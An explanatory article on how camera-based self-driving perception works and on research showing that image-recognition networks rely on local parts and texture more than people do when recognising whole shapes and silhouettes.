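# How reliable is camera-based perception in self-driving cars, and why are silhouettes hard for it?

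## How does a camera-based car work out what is on the road?

In a car that drives itself or helps a person drive, perception is the part of the system that uses sensor data to continuously estimate what is around the car, where those things are and how they are moving. In a camera-based car, the data is mostly or entirely video, and neural networks interpret it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train the network by running it on many examples, and a training procedure adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the error in the output.

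The three main sensors on self-driving cars are cameras, radar and lidar. A camera measures the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction. Radar sends out radio waves and uses their echoes to measure how far away objects are and how fast they are approaching or receding. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to measure the distance to many thousands of points, which gives the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, uses all three. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes Tesla's system as relying exclusively on cameras. Other developers dispute that choice.

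### From light to features

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 50 metres ahead. Each pixel on the camera's sensor collects light from the scene for a few milliseconds and converts the total into a number. The computer receives a grid of these numbers, in which nothing yet marks off the pedestrian from the road. Through a typical forward camera, a 1.7-metre adult 50 metres away might fill a strip about 70 pixels tall. Tesla's cars have seven or eight cameras of about 5 megapixels each, according to the company's head of AI, Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, put the frame rate at about 36 a second, or one frame every 28 milliseconds. A car at 100 km/h covers roughly 0.8 metres in that time.

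A convolutional network, the design behind most image recognition in the 2010s, starts with very small patches of the image. It processes them with a filter, for instance a three-by-three square of weights. The network multiplies the nine pixels under the filter by the nine weights, adds up the results, then moves the filter along and repeats this across the whole image. If a filter has −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right, the sum on plain tarmac is zero. Where a dark coat (brightness 10) meets a bright wall (brightness 200) on its right, the sum is 3 × (200 − 10) = 570. The output is a map of one kind of vertical edge, where dark changes to bright from left to right. Real networks learn many such filters in training.

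A second layer applies filters to the maps from the first, so its outputs depend on combinations of edges, such as corners, curves and striped textures. Each of these is a local feature, a detail visible in a small patch of the image. The patch that each output covers grows from layer to layer. With three-by-three filters, an output of the second layer covers five by five pixels of the original image, and an output of the third covers seven by seven. If every layer also halves the resolution, the patch grows much faster, and one output of the fifth layer covers 63 by 63 pixels, nearly the height of the distant pedestrian. The network therefore combines information about the whole figure only in its later layers.

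A transformer, the design that also underlies large language models, removes this restriction. It cuts the image into patches, often 16 pixels square, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. In an operation called attention, the network then computes three more lists of numbers for every patch: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of patch *i* with the key of patch *j* entry by entry and adds up the products to get a score. It rescales the scores for patch *i* into positive weights that sum to one, and the new content of patch *i* is the weighted average of all the values. A patch showing a front wheel can therefore take in information from a patch showing a rear wheel on the other side of the image in a single layer. However, a trained network may not rely on such distant relations when local texture is enough to get the training examples right.

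Attention also takes a lot of computation, because it compares every patch with every other. One 5-megapixel frame gives about 19,500 patches of that size and some 380 million pairs. Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of video from all of a Tesla's cameras, with route and speed data, would be around two billion tokens, which the network must reduce to roughly two tokens, for the next steering command and the next acceleration. Many driving networks therefore compress the images first, often with convolution, and apply attention to the smaller result.

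### From features to a moving object

A network can use the same features for several tasks. Classification names what an image or region contains, and localisation finds where it is. Detection does both. The network proposes rectangular boxes, each with a class label (such as "pedestrian") and a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software discards boxes that score below a chosen threshold. Other networks label every pixel as road, kerb, vehicle or person, which gives an outline instead of a box. Occupancy prediction estimates which parts of the surrounding space are filled, without naming what fills them.

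Once the network has drawn a box around an object in the image, it still has to estimate how far away the object is. An object's height in pixels equals its real height times the camera's focal length (in pixels), divided by its distance. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a 1.7-metre adult at 50 metres is 68 pixels tall, and a 1.2-metre child at 35 metres is about the same height in the image. The network cannot tell them apart by size alone in a single image, so it has to use other cues, such as where the feet meet the road or having recognised that the figure is a child. If it misidentifies an object, it can therefore misjudge the distance too.

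Two cameras with overlapping views help a car estimate distance, because a nearby object shifts more between the views than a far one. The shift in pixels is the focal length times the gap between the cameras, divided by the distance. For cameras 20 centimetres apart with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, an object at 50 metres shifts by 8 pixels. An error of half a pixel in matching the views changes the distance estimate by about 3 metres at 50 metres and by over 12 at 100 metres, because the error grows with the square of the distance. Motion also provides a second viewpoint, since a moving car's camera takes successive frames from different places. This works well for parked cars and posts, but a walking pedestrian also moves between frames, so the calculation has to separate the two movements. Distances to objects straight ahead are also hard to estimate, since these objects barely shift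 as the car approaches. Elluswamy mentions that rebuilding scenes from Tesla's video is difficult for a related reason, because cars mostly travel forward in a line and their cameras gain little sideways separation between views. Driving networks seldom apply these formulas explicitly. They learn from examples to combine the same cues, often by transferring features from all the cameras onto one map of the scene from above.

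Tracking links detections over time. The software predicts where the pedestrian from the last frame should be now, matches that prediction to the nearest suitable detection, and updates the position and speed. A good tracker keeps a pedestrian in the estimate for a moment after a van hides them. It can also suppress flickering detections by requiring an object to appear in, say, five frames before it counts. This adds a delay of a seventh of a second, during which a car at 100 km/h travels nearly 4 metres.

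The prediction stage then forecasts the paths of other road users over several seconds. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a set of Waymo slides by Vanhoucke, describes a method that treats a path as a sentence and small movements as its words, so that a network built like a language model can continue it. Planning then selects a path and speed for the car, and control turns these into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. For the car to brake in time for the pedestrian at the kerb, the stages before planning must predict early enough that the pedestrian will cross its path.

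### Separate modules and end-to-end networks

Nebot and Berrio Perez recount that for two decades developers built these stages as separate modules with carefully specified interfaces. This makes faults easier to find, because an engineer can inspect what each module passed to the next, but it also loses information. If the perception module reports only "pedestrian, 40 metres", the possibility that the figure was a signpost never reaches the planner. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers may tune a perception module for detection scores that are only weakly related to good driving.

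Developers train an end-to-end system as a whole to turn sensor data into a driving path or a set of controls. The network commonly learns first by imitating human drivers and then through reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, often in simulation, and receives higher scores for safe and smooth ones. The term has become loose, and Guan and colleagues point out that many systems called end-to-end still contain object lists, maps or occupancy estimates. They explain that these systems count as end-to-end because all their parts are trained to improve the driving output.

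Tesla is the best-known case. AIwire (2023) reported that in early 2023 Tesla's software turned the views of eight cameras into a three-dimensional output of obstacles, their motion, lanes and traffic lights. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software replaced the hand-written driving code with a single network in 2024. Elluswamy said in October 2025 that the system no longer performs explicit perception of vehicles or road boundaries. In June 2026, in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, he again described one large network that turns raw sensor data into the next action. Faisal (2026) reports in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* that the term "end-to-end driving network" appears in the release notes for version 15, which reached its first customers in November 2026.

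Elluswamy's main argument for the design is that good driving consists of small value judgements that nobody can write down as rules. For example, a car that meets a deep puddle has to weigh driving through it against briefly crossing into an empty oncoming lane. A car also has to judge how early to brake for an obstacle, which depends on speed, comfort and the situation. Waymo's objection, in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), is that a network running straight from pixels to steering is a black box whose failures are hard to explain or catch.

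Other makers fall somewhere in between. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Wayve and Waabi with Tesla as developers of end-to-end systems. Rivian also describes an end-to-end model, but feeds it data from radar and lidar as well as 11 cameras, so an end-to-end system need not rely on cameras alone. NVIDIA, whose software Mercedes-Benz is putting in its CLA model, runs an end-to-end system for the core driving, with a conventional safety system as a guardrail. Mobileye, a large supplier of driver assistance, uses separate layers for perception, decisions and planning, and argues in *What are some common misconceptions in the AV industry* that such a system is easier to explain and validate.

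Waymo's design is a hybrid. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time, and a second, a vision-language model (a model trained on images and text that can answer questions about a picture in words), for rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. A third component uses the results of both to predict what other road users will do and generate paths for the car. Training signals run through the whole model, as in an end-to-end system, but it also produces explicit objects, and a separate layer checks each proposed path before the car follows it. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that people exaggerate the contrast between the two companies, which seems right based on these descriptions. The remaining difference is whether the system produces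 explicit objects and independently checks the path before the car acts. This account relies largely on what the companies choose to publish about themselves.

Perception errors are easier to measure in a modular car, where an engineer can count each pedestrian who was not given a box. An end-to-end car may not produce boxes. Tesla's network can output detections, occupancy and explanations in words on request, but Elluswamy presents these as debugging tools and notes that only the control actions matter in the car. A correct label in these outputs is evidence that the information was available somewhere in the network, but weaker evidence that the braking depended on it.

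### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a real object that the system fails to detect, and a false alarm is a detection that matches no real object. Precision is the share of detections that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that the system detects, and the miss rate is the share it misses. The counts below are invented and show how one detector might perform at two confidence thresholds in a test with 100 pedestrians.

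| Threshold | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (strict) | 80 | 20 | 5 | 80/85 = 94% | 80/100 = 80% |
| 0.3 (lenient) | 95 | 5 | 95 | 95/190 = 50% | 95/100 = 95% |

With the same network in every row, lowering the threshold found 15 more pedestrians but added 90 false alarms. Precision or recall alone is therefore not very informative. Both also depend on how strictly the tester judges position. A common rule accepts a predicted box if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. Two boxes of equal size just pass if one is shifted sideways from the other by a third of its width.

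Missed detections tend to come in runs, because whatever hid a pedestrian in one frame, such as low light or an unusual posture, is usually still there in the next. If misses were independent, a single one would matter less, since a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame out of ten would miss five in a row only once in 100,000 times. Tracking cannot fill in frames missed before the pedestrian is first detected.

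In a car, the threshold determines how often the system brakes for nothing and how often it fails to brake when it should. If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the chance of a person ahead exceeds about one in 1,000. But at 36 frames a second the system makes about 130,000 judgements an hour, so one false alarm in every 100,000 frames would mean more than one needless stop per hour. Sudden stops can lead to rear-end collisions, and drivers who experience them often may turn the system off. Designers reduce the problem by making the car slow gently while evidence accumulates, which works only if some evidence arrives early. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires a better detector.

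### Driver assistance and automated driving

How much a miss matters also depends on whether a person is there to catch it. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving systems into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, driver assistance, the system steers and brakes while a human supervises at all times. At Level 3, the human may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4, automated driving, the system drives without human supervision, but only within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is designed for. For example, Tesla's taxi service in Austin ran cars without a human driver only below 40 miles per hour in 2025, according to Elluswamy.

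The levels describe who is responsible, not how good the software is. Tesla tells owners that the features of *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* "do not make the vehicle autonomous", so the product is Level 2 despite its name. The CLA's system is also Level 2, although it can navigate from one city address to another. The trade label for such products, "L2++", is not an SAE level. Waymo's taxis operate at Level 4. According to Faisal, version 15 of Tesla's system shares its vision encoder, the part of the network that turns camera images into features, with the company's driverless taxis. Much the same perception can therefore run with or without a supervisor.

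Waymo argues that improving a driver-assistance system until it needs no driver is a "false summit", because only driving without a human reveals the situations that a supervisor would otherwise handle. The company has an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but human supervision can indeed hide a system's failures. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that the safety of a supervised system depends on both the network's driving and the human's ability to step in. Its collision record measures the two together, so it leaves out cases where the cameras missed a pedestrian but the driver saw them and avoided a collision.

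## How does recognising parts differ from recognising a whole shape?

The later layers of a convolutional network cover an entire figure, so they could detect how its parts fit together, but the design does not guarantee that they do. From about 2016, psychologists and computer scientists compared people with the standard image-recognition networks of the time, and most found that the networks relied far more on the parts than people did. These studies mainly used image classifiers and did not test any car's perception software.

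In a picture of a bear, the curve of an ear and the tip of a claw are local features. The fur is a texture, a region whose patches are statistically alike and could replace one another. The outline is the line between the bear and the background, and filling it with a single colour gives a silhouette. The configuration is the arrangement of the parts, with the head at one end of the back, the ears on top of the head and the legs underneath.

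Suppose someone cuts a bear's silhouette into pieces and reassembles them with the head under the belly and a leg on the back. This changes the arrangement of the parts but preserves almost every local feature, except those along the cuts. Whole-shape (configural) recognition depends on the arrangement, so it should fail on the reassembled bear. A system that only checks which parts are present should still classify it as a bear.

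*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) begins with a similar pair of pictures. One is a black silhouette of a bear, with no fur or background and most of its curves simplified to straight lines. The other is a scrambled photograph of a bear, which keeps the fur and surroundings but breaks up the shape. People recognise the silhouette far more easily.

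### Why people use arrangement

An object's surface changes with the light and the material, while the arrangement of its parts stays roughly the same. Someone who has never seen a glass elephant can name one at once, and people can recognise a horse from a few pencil lines. They can also recognise objects without accurate local detail. In a classic demonstration, the psychologist Fred Attneave replaced the curves of a cat's outline with straight segments, and viewers still recognised the cat. Arrangement also helps when one object hides part of another. A viewer who knows how a cyclist and a bicycle fit together can connect a wheel on one side of a lamp post with a shoulder on the other.

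Brain recordings suggest that people process the arrangement of parts partly separately from local detail. *The Contribution of Configural Shape to Object Recognition* (Samet, Kahlon and colleagues, 2025) used scalp electrodes to compare responses to intact animal silhouettes with responses to silhouettes whose parts were in the wrong places. The difference between the responses peaked about 350 milliseconds after the picture appeared, over the right side of the brain. Responses in a companion experiment, which reflected local curvature as well as overall shape, peaked at 150 to 250 milliseconds. The later difference disappeared when the animals were upside down. It also appeared only for animals that people found much harder to recognise after the rearrangement, which links it to recognition rather than to an incidental difference between the pictures.

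### Why a network that labels photographs can do without it

The networks in these studies learned from ImageNet, whose standard training set has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. For each photograph, the network outputs a probability for every category, and training raises the probability of the correct one. With the usual measure of error, the pressure to raise the correct category's score is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network already gives that category. The pressure is 0.9 when *p* is 0.1, but only 0.02 when *p* is 0.98. If fur and an ear have already brought *p* to 0.98 for a photograph of a bear, further training on that photograph does little to teach the network how the head, back and legs fit together.

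Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call the result a shortcut, meaning a decision rule that works on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. Their example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network scored well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned the positions. A person would have used shape, but position predicted the right answer equally well in the training pictures. A convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut, since it applies the same filters everywhere. Larger datasets do not necessarily help. If most photographs of cows show grass, grass will still be a good predictor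 of "cow" after a million more such photographs are added.

How far can a network get on ImageNet without any information about arrangement? Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks called BagNets to find out. A BagNet examines one small patch at a time, computes how strongly the patch supports each category, and averages the results over the image. For a category *c* and *N* patches, the score is

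*S*(*c*) = [*e*(*c*, 1) + *e*(*c*, 2) + … + *e*(*c*, *N*)] / *N*,

where *e*(*c*, *i*) is the evidence for *c* in patch *i*. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so moving the patches around leaves the score unchanged. For such a model, five loose wheels are stronger evidence for "bicycle" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

A BagNet using patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of the image's area, had the right category among its top five guesses for 87.6% of the test photographs. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, the figure was 80.5%, the level of AlexNet, the network that started the boom in deep learning for images in 2012. Some useful patches did not show the object. For example, the BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera.

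BagNets prove that a network can label these photographs without using arrangement, but not that ordinary networks work the same way. Brendel and Bethge found that VGG-16, a popular network of the time, behaved much like BagNets. When they scrambled photographs into texture-like versions that people found very hard to recognise, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. Parts of the image more than 30 pixels apart also had little joint effect on its output. Deeper and more accurate networks combined distant parts more. What counts as local also depends on the size of the object in the image. A 33-pixel patch is a small part of a bear that fills the frame, but covers about half the height of a pedestrian who is 68 pixels tall.

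### Glass animals, outlines and silhouettes

Baker and colleagues tested AlexNet and the deeper VGG-19 on pictures that people name easily. They usually counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the network's top five, which would happen by chance once in 200 times. The table shows the results for VGG-19, which did better than AlexNet wherever they tested both.

| Pictures | Right label in the top five |
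|---|---|
| Silhouettes filled with another object's texture | 8 of 40 (by shape) |
| Glass figurines | 2 of 20 |
| Outlines | 2 of 40 |
| Black silhouettes on white | 20 of 40 |
| Red silhouettes on white | 9 of 40 |
| White silhouettes on black | 7 of 40 |
| Black silhouettes with scrambled parts | 5 of 6 |
| Black silhouettes with jagged edges | 0 of 6 |

The texture swaps produced pictures such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball and a camel with zebra stripes. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape in 5 of the 40 pictures and the texture in 4. For an aeroplane filled with otter fur, its first three choices were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook". Its top five choices included the correct shape for 7 of the 20 man-made objects and 1 of the 20 animals.

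The glass figurines kept an object's shape but lost its natural surface. Neither network ranked the right label first for any figurine. VGG-19 labelled a goose "web site" and a polar bear "can opener", and it often named glass or metal kitchenware. One of its two successes was a grand piano, but it then failed on five other glass pianos.

The networks did no better on outlines, even though outlines remove the misleading surface. "Envelope" was among VGG-19's top five labels for 19 of the 40 outlines, probably because thin black lines on white resemble writing on paper. The network may also treat the line itself as a thin object rather than the edge of something solid, which could explain labels such as "hook" and "safety pin". Performance was much better on filled silhouettes, which remove this ambiguity. When Baker and colleagues turned the same 40 silhouettes into outlines, the network's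 score fell from 20 to 3.

The network's silhouette results also depended heavily on the colour of the uniform fill, which a person would disregard as uninformative. The network labelled a black cannon correctly, but its top five labels for a red cannon of the same shape included "fire engine". Baker and colleagues suggest that black did best partly because some training photographs show objects against a sunset or another bright light, where they look nearly black.

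Naming half of the black silhouettes correctly is still far better than chance. In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) reported that their networks named about 40% of silhouettes, and argued that human-like sensitivity to shape emerges when a network learns from ordinary photographs. The wrong answers helped Baker and colleagues to interpret these successes. VGG-19 labelled the bear with straightened edges "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", and AlexNet labelled a lion a goose. None of these has the overall shape of the animal, but a warplane has straight edges joined by short curves. Baker and colleagues proposed that the networks use local pieces of the contour, such as the claw of a hammer, but not the way the pieces fit together. This would also explain the better scores on man-made objects, which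 more often have a distinctive part.

### Scrambled parts and jagged edges

To test this idea, the researchers took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had labelled correctly: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. First they rearranged the parts of each object while keeping most of the local curves. VGG-19 still had the right label in its top five for every object except the shirt, for which it gave "sweatshirt". Ten students who saw the pictures for one second each named 97% of the intact silhouettes, but only 23% of the scrambled ones according to the paper's results section, or 28% according to its abstract and its table of individual objects. Unlimited time raised the score for scrambled objects only to 37%.

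The researchers then did the reverse, keeping the overall shape of the six objects but giving them sawtooth edges. Ten other students named 92% of these after one second, but VGG-19's top five labels did not include the right one for any of the six. Its answers included poodles and curly-coated retrievers, whose ragged coats have similar edges. The pictures' unfamiliarity alone cannot explain the failure, because the scrambled silhouettes were just as unlike ordinary photographs and the network labelled most of them correctly.

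The comparison with people was not quite even, since the network had five attempts at each object and the students had one. The students' low score on scrambled objects also partly reflects good judgement, as all of them remarked that these were not real examples of the objects, and one described the violin as pieces of a broken guitar. Still, the rearrangement changed the students' answers and mostly left the network's labels unchanged, which is the difference the experiment was designed to find. The rearrangement did affect the network somewhat. On average, it gave the right label about twice as high a probability when the object was intact.

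A later experiment used much simpler shapes. Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023), in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, describe how some of them had trained networks to tell squares from circles. The networks then classified a square as a circle if its sides were made of small curved pieces, and a circle as a square if it was made of small corners. AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, a newer network with 50 layers, gave broadly similar results. The networks' answers depended on the small elements themselves, even though a square can be made of any elements if they are in the right positions relative to one another.

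In 2022 Nicholas Baker and James Elder returned to scrambled objects, using animal silhouettes they called "Frankensteins", which had the right local features in the wrong places. York University's *Study: Even smartest AI models don't match human visual processing* (2022) reports that the rearrangement confused people but not the networks. Changes to training and design meant to make networks more like the brain did not produce configural processing, or sensitivity to how parts are arranged. No network accurately predicted people's answers picture by picture, which matters because a network can match people's average accuracy while making errors on different pictures.

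Elder warned that such shortcuts could be dangerous in video systems that monitor traffic safety. In a busy street, vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians block one another, so the eye receives "a jumble of disconnected fragments" that the brain has to group into objects. A system that handles each fragment separately could misjudge the risk to a pedestrian or cyclist. This is plausible, but the experiment measured how networks classify isolated silhouettes. In a street, a system may also be able to use motion, several views and the surrounding scene.

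### Texture against shape

In the best-known study of the period, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested which cue a network follows when texture and shape conflict. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface of another, to make 1,280 images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and four networks sorted the images into 16 categories. The shape bias is *S* / (*S* + *T*), where *S* is the number of answers that match the shape and *T* is the number that match the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. People still showed a substantial shape bias when told to answer by texture.

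Shape bias leaves out answers that match neither cue. A network that gives 22 shape answers and 78 texture answers to 100 pictures has a shape bias of 22%, and so does one that gives 11 and 39 and gets the other 50 wrong. This matters because many of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks, as Geirhos and colleagues note. Answers that match neither cue also matter in interpreting the texture-swap test by Baker and colleagues, which they summarised in 2023 as showing that networks classify by texture. That claim is stronger than the original numbers support. VGG-19 gave the texture label a higher probability than the shape label in 23 of 40 pictures, but its first choice matched neither label in 31 of the 40.

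Geirhos and colleagues also showed that the texture bias came largely from the training pictures. They repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. Training a ResNet-50 on the repainted pictures raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. A BagNet that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right category in its top five for 70% of the ordinary photographs, but for only 10% of the repainted ones, even after training on them. Training on both sets and then again on the ordinary photographs also improved object detection, raising a standard score from 70.7 to 75.1.

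Even a high shape bias doesn't show that a network recognises whole shapes, because it could label the elephant-skinned cat "cat" from a single pointed ear. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) make this point in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, along with other criticisms of the test. They point out that the "textures" also carried colour and pieces of contour. The texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave it more weight in any network that adds up evidence across the image. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons of the categories, which may have nudged them towards shape.

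Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy a network kept. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% when they smoothed away texture and 83% when they cut the photograph into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the tiles, but only 28% with a six-by-six grid. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, which contradicts the claim about texture but fits the results for scrambled silhouettes. Twenty people kept 76% of their accuracy with the six-by-six grid, the condition in which they did worst. So people can also recognise objects without the arrangement when the tiles still show colour, fur and eyes. The scrambled silhouettes were hard for them because each piece contained so little other information.

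The six-by-six result also shows that an ordinary ResNet-50 does not work just like a BagNet. The network lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy, even though the tiles were about 37 pixels wide, slightly larger than the patches from which a BagNet can label most photographs. Either the network relied on features larger than a tile, or the false edges between the tiles caused errors.

### How much the experiments can support

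Some of the evidence comes from very few pictures. Five successes out of six are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. Baker and colleagues also chose the six objects because VGG-19 had labelled the intact versions correctly. The contrast between scrambled parts and jagged edges is persuasive mainly because later experiments with squares, circles and animals supported it. Several of the same researchers ran those experiments, but Brendel and Bethge reached a similar conclusion about VGG-16 by a different method.

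A more fundamental objection is that a network may contain information about shape that its final answer does not reflect. Baker and colleagues call this "the latency problem" and accept that a wrong label cannot rule it out. Researchers can look for this information by training a simple classifier on the network's internal features. *Shape or Texture* (2021) describes an earlier study that did this with repainted images, and argues that predicting one label per image is too crude because it does not show which pixels the network assigns to the object. Burgert and colleagues, reviewing this work, say that the deeper layers contain shape features but networks do not use them consistently. This would be fairly good news for a driving system, because further training might teach it to use the information.

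The 2023 study by Baker and colleagues tested whether such information was present for relations between shapes. They trained AlexNet to decide whether two irregular blobs had the same shape, regardless of size and position. When they retrained only the last layer, which can use only what the network has already learned to represent, accuracy was 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. When they retrained all the layers, accuracy reached 82% on the training blobs but fell to 58% on new blobs and 50% on rectangles, where the network classified every pair as "same". ResNet-50 did not exceed 56% even in training. Six students worked out the rule from feedback on 150 pictures, were right about 90% of the time by the second block of 50, and did about as well on the new blobs and the rectangles.

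Results for the other relations were mixed. ResNet-50 learned to tell whether a dot lay inside or outside a closed curve with 99.8% accuracy on pictures like those in training, while AlexNet reached 74%. Baker and colleagues concluded from follow-up tests that the networks were not using enclosure itself, and considered whether they were using the distance from the dot to the curve instead. The networks also learned to judge which of two polygons had more sides when the polygons had three to five, but performed at chance with six to ten. High accuracy on familiar pictures was therefore weak evidence that a network had learned the relation, though these artificial tasks also differ from recognising an object such as a bear.

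The networks were also old. AlexNet dates from 2012, VGG from 2014 and ResNet-50 from 2015, and most of these studies used versions trained only on labelled photographs. Elder speculated in 2022 that networks would need to learn a broader range of tasks than naming objects before they could match people's sensitivity to arrangement. A ResNet-50 with the same design but more modern training methods kept 62% of its accuracy on Burgert and colleagues' six-by-six grid, compared with 28% for the ordinary version.

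## Have newer vision models learned to recognise whole shapes?

Some newer vision models have at least partly learned to recognise whole shapes. Several networks released since 2023 perform nearly as well as people on a test that requires sensitivity to how parts are arranged. But many recent models still do badly on silhouettes, and results differ so much between tests that no single score is a good guide to this ability. Some of the confusion comes from shape bias, for years the standard measure of progress.

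### Why shape bias is a poor measure

Shape bias is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers, so it can rise without any improvement in the use of shape. Suppose a network gives 20 shape answers and 60 texture answers to 100 pictures in which shape and texture conflict. Its shape bias is 25%. If further training makes it ignore most textures and its texture answers fall to 5, its shape bias rises to 80%, even if it still gives only 20 shape answers. A network could even reach 100% with a single correct answer, because answers that match neither shape nor texture do not count, according to *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2024).

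Real networks show a similar pattern. In the 2024 study, Doshi and colleagues compared each network's internal features for a photograph with its features for altered copies. Their index is the average similarity after shifting, rotating or resizing the photograph, minus the similarity after cutting it into tiles and shuffling them. Training a ResNet-50 on repainted photographs raised its shape bias sharply, as Geirhos and colleagues had found, but raised its index only from 0.242 to 0.250. The index also has a flaw, because it gives networks a lower score for being sensitive to rotation, even though people are too. That flaw doesn't explain why the index barely changed when shape bias rose so much.

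### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that a network cannot pass just by ignoring texture. Each item is a pair of pictures made of the same 16 square pieces in a four-by-four grid. The pieces might show a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

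The researchers made the pairs with an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step. At every step, the generator estimated the noise twice, once with the pieces in their original order and a prompt for a wolf, and once with the pieces shuffled and a prompt for an elephant. It then put the second estimate back into the original order, added it to the first and used the sum to update the picture. The pieces gradually came to fit both animals. The prompts asked for simple black paint on a grey background.

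The Configural Shape Score (CSS) is the share of pairs in which a network names both objects correctly:

*CSS* = [*b*(1) + *b*(2) + … + *b*(*N*)] / *N*,

where *b*(*i*) is 1 if both answers for pair *i* are right and 0 otherwise. The test has 72 pairs and nine possible animals, so guessing gives a score of 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, or about 1.2%. A network that only checks which pieces are present must give the same answer to both pictures in a pair. It could name half of the individual pictures and still score zero.

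Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. The best scored almost as well as people, who saw each picture for three quarters of a second and then chose from nine icons. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of a network's score, as two vision transformers of the same size (ViT-B/16) show. One learned from labelled photographs in the usual way, while the other, SigLIP, learned to match images with their captions.

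| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 76.4% | 23.6% (17 of 72 pairs) |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 75.0% | 77.8% (56 of 72 pairs) |

The older ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. DINOv2, a family of transformers, learns from images without labels or captions, and its base-sized version scored 61.1%, so captions are not essential for doing well. However, the table does not isolate the effect of the training method, because SigLIP also learned from far more images. Captioned web images include many drawings and paintings, which may have helped with painted test pictures.

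Shuffling the pieces also creates new joins, and a network might recognise an animal from the narrow strip where two pieces meet. To check this, the researchers tested BagNets, which add up evidence from small patches. These patches can straddle a join, but the BagNets named both animals in only one to four of the 72 pairs. Training on repainted pictures or on images altered to fool the network raised shape bias considerably but barely changed the CSS. Removing the conflicting texture from the background of the old test pictures also raised shape bias, without any change to the networks.

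### How the successful networks use distant parts

Doshi and colleagues blocked some of the attention connections between patches in a trained transformer, the base-sized DINOv2, which divides an image into 256 patches. They restricted one layer at a time, letting each patch attend either only to patches within one or two steps of it or only to patches further away. A separate token that collects information for the final answer could still attend to everything.

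The CSS fell sharply when patches in the middle layers could attend only to their neighbours, but hardly changed when they could attend only to distant patches. Early and late layers depended less on distant patches, as did the supervised ViT-B/16 as a whole. The researchers concluded that interactions beyond a distance of two patches are both necessary and sufficient for a high CSS.

The experiment shows that DINOv2 needs information from beyond a patch's immediate neighbourhood. It is weaker evidence that distance itself matters, because the two conditions cut off very different amounts of the image. A patch has at most 12 others within two steps, so keeping only those neighbours cut off about 95% of the image, while keeping only the more distant patches cut off about 5%. Each piece of the anagram was also more than four patches wide, so some of the "long-range" connections lay within a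 single piece.

A comparison of internal features supports the same conclusion without blocking anything. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another network trained with captions, two pictures made of the same pieces had the most similar features, even if they showed different animals. Just past the middle of the network, the features of pictures showing the same animal began to grow more similar. By the last layers, sharing the same pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, shared pieces affected similarity more than the animal did, all the way to the final layer. The researchers found only a slight trace of information about shape in ResNet-50, which bears on the objection that older networks may contain such information without showing it in their answers.

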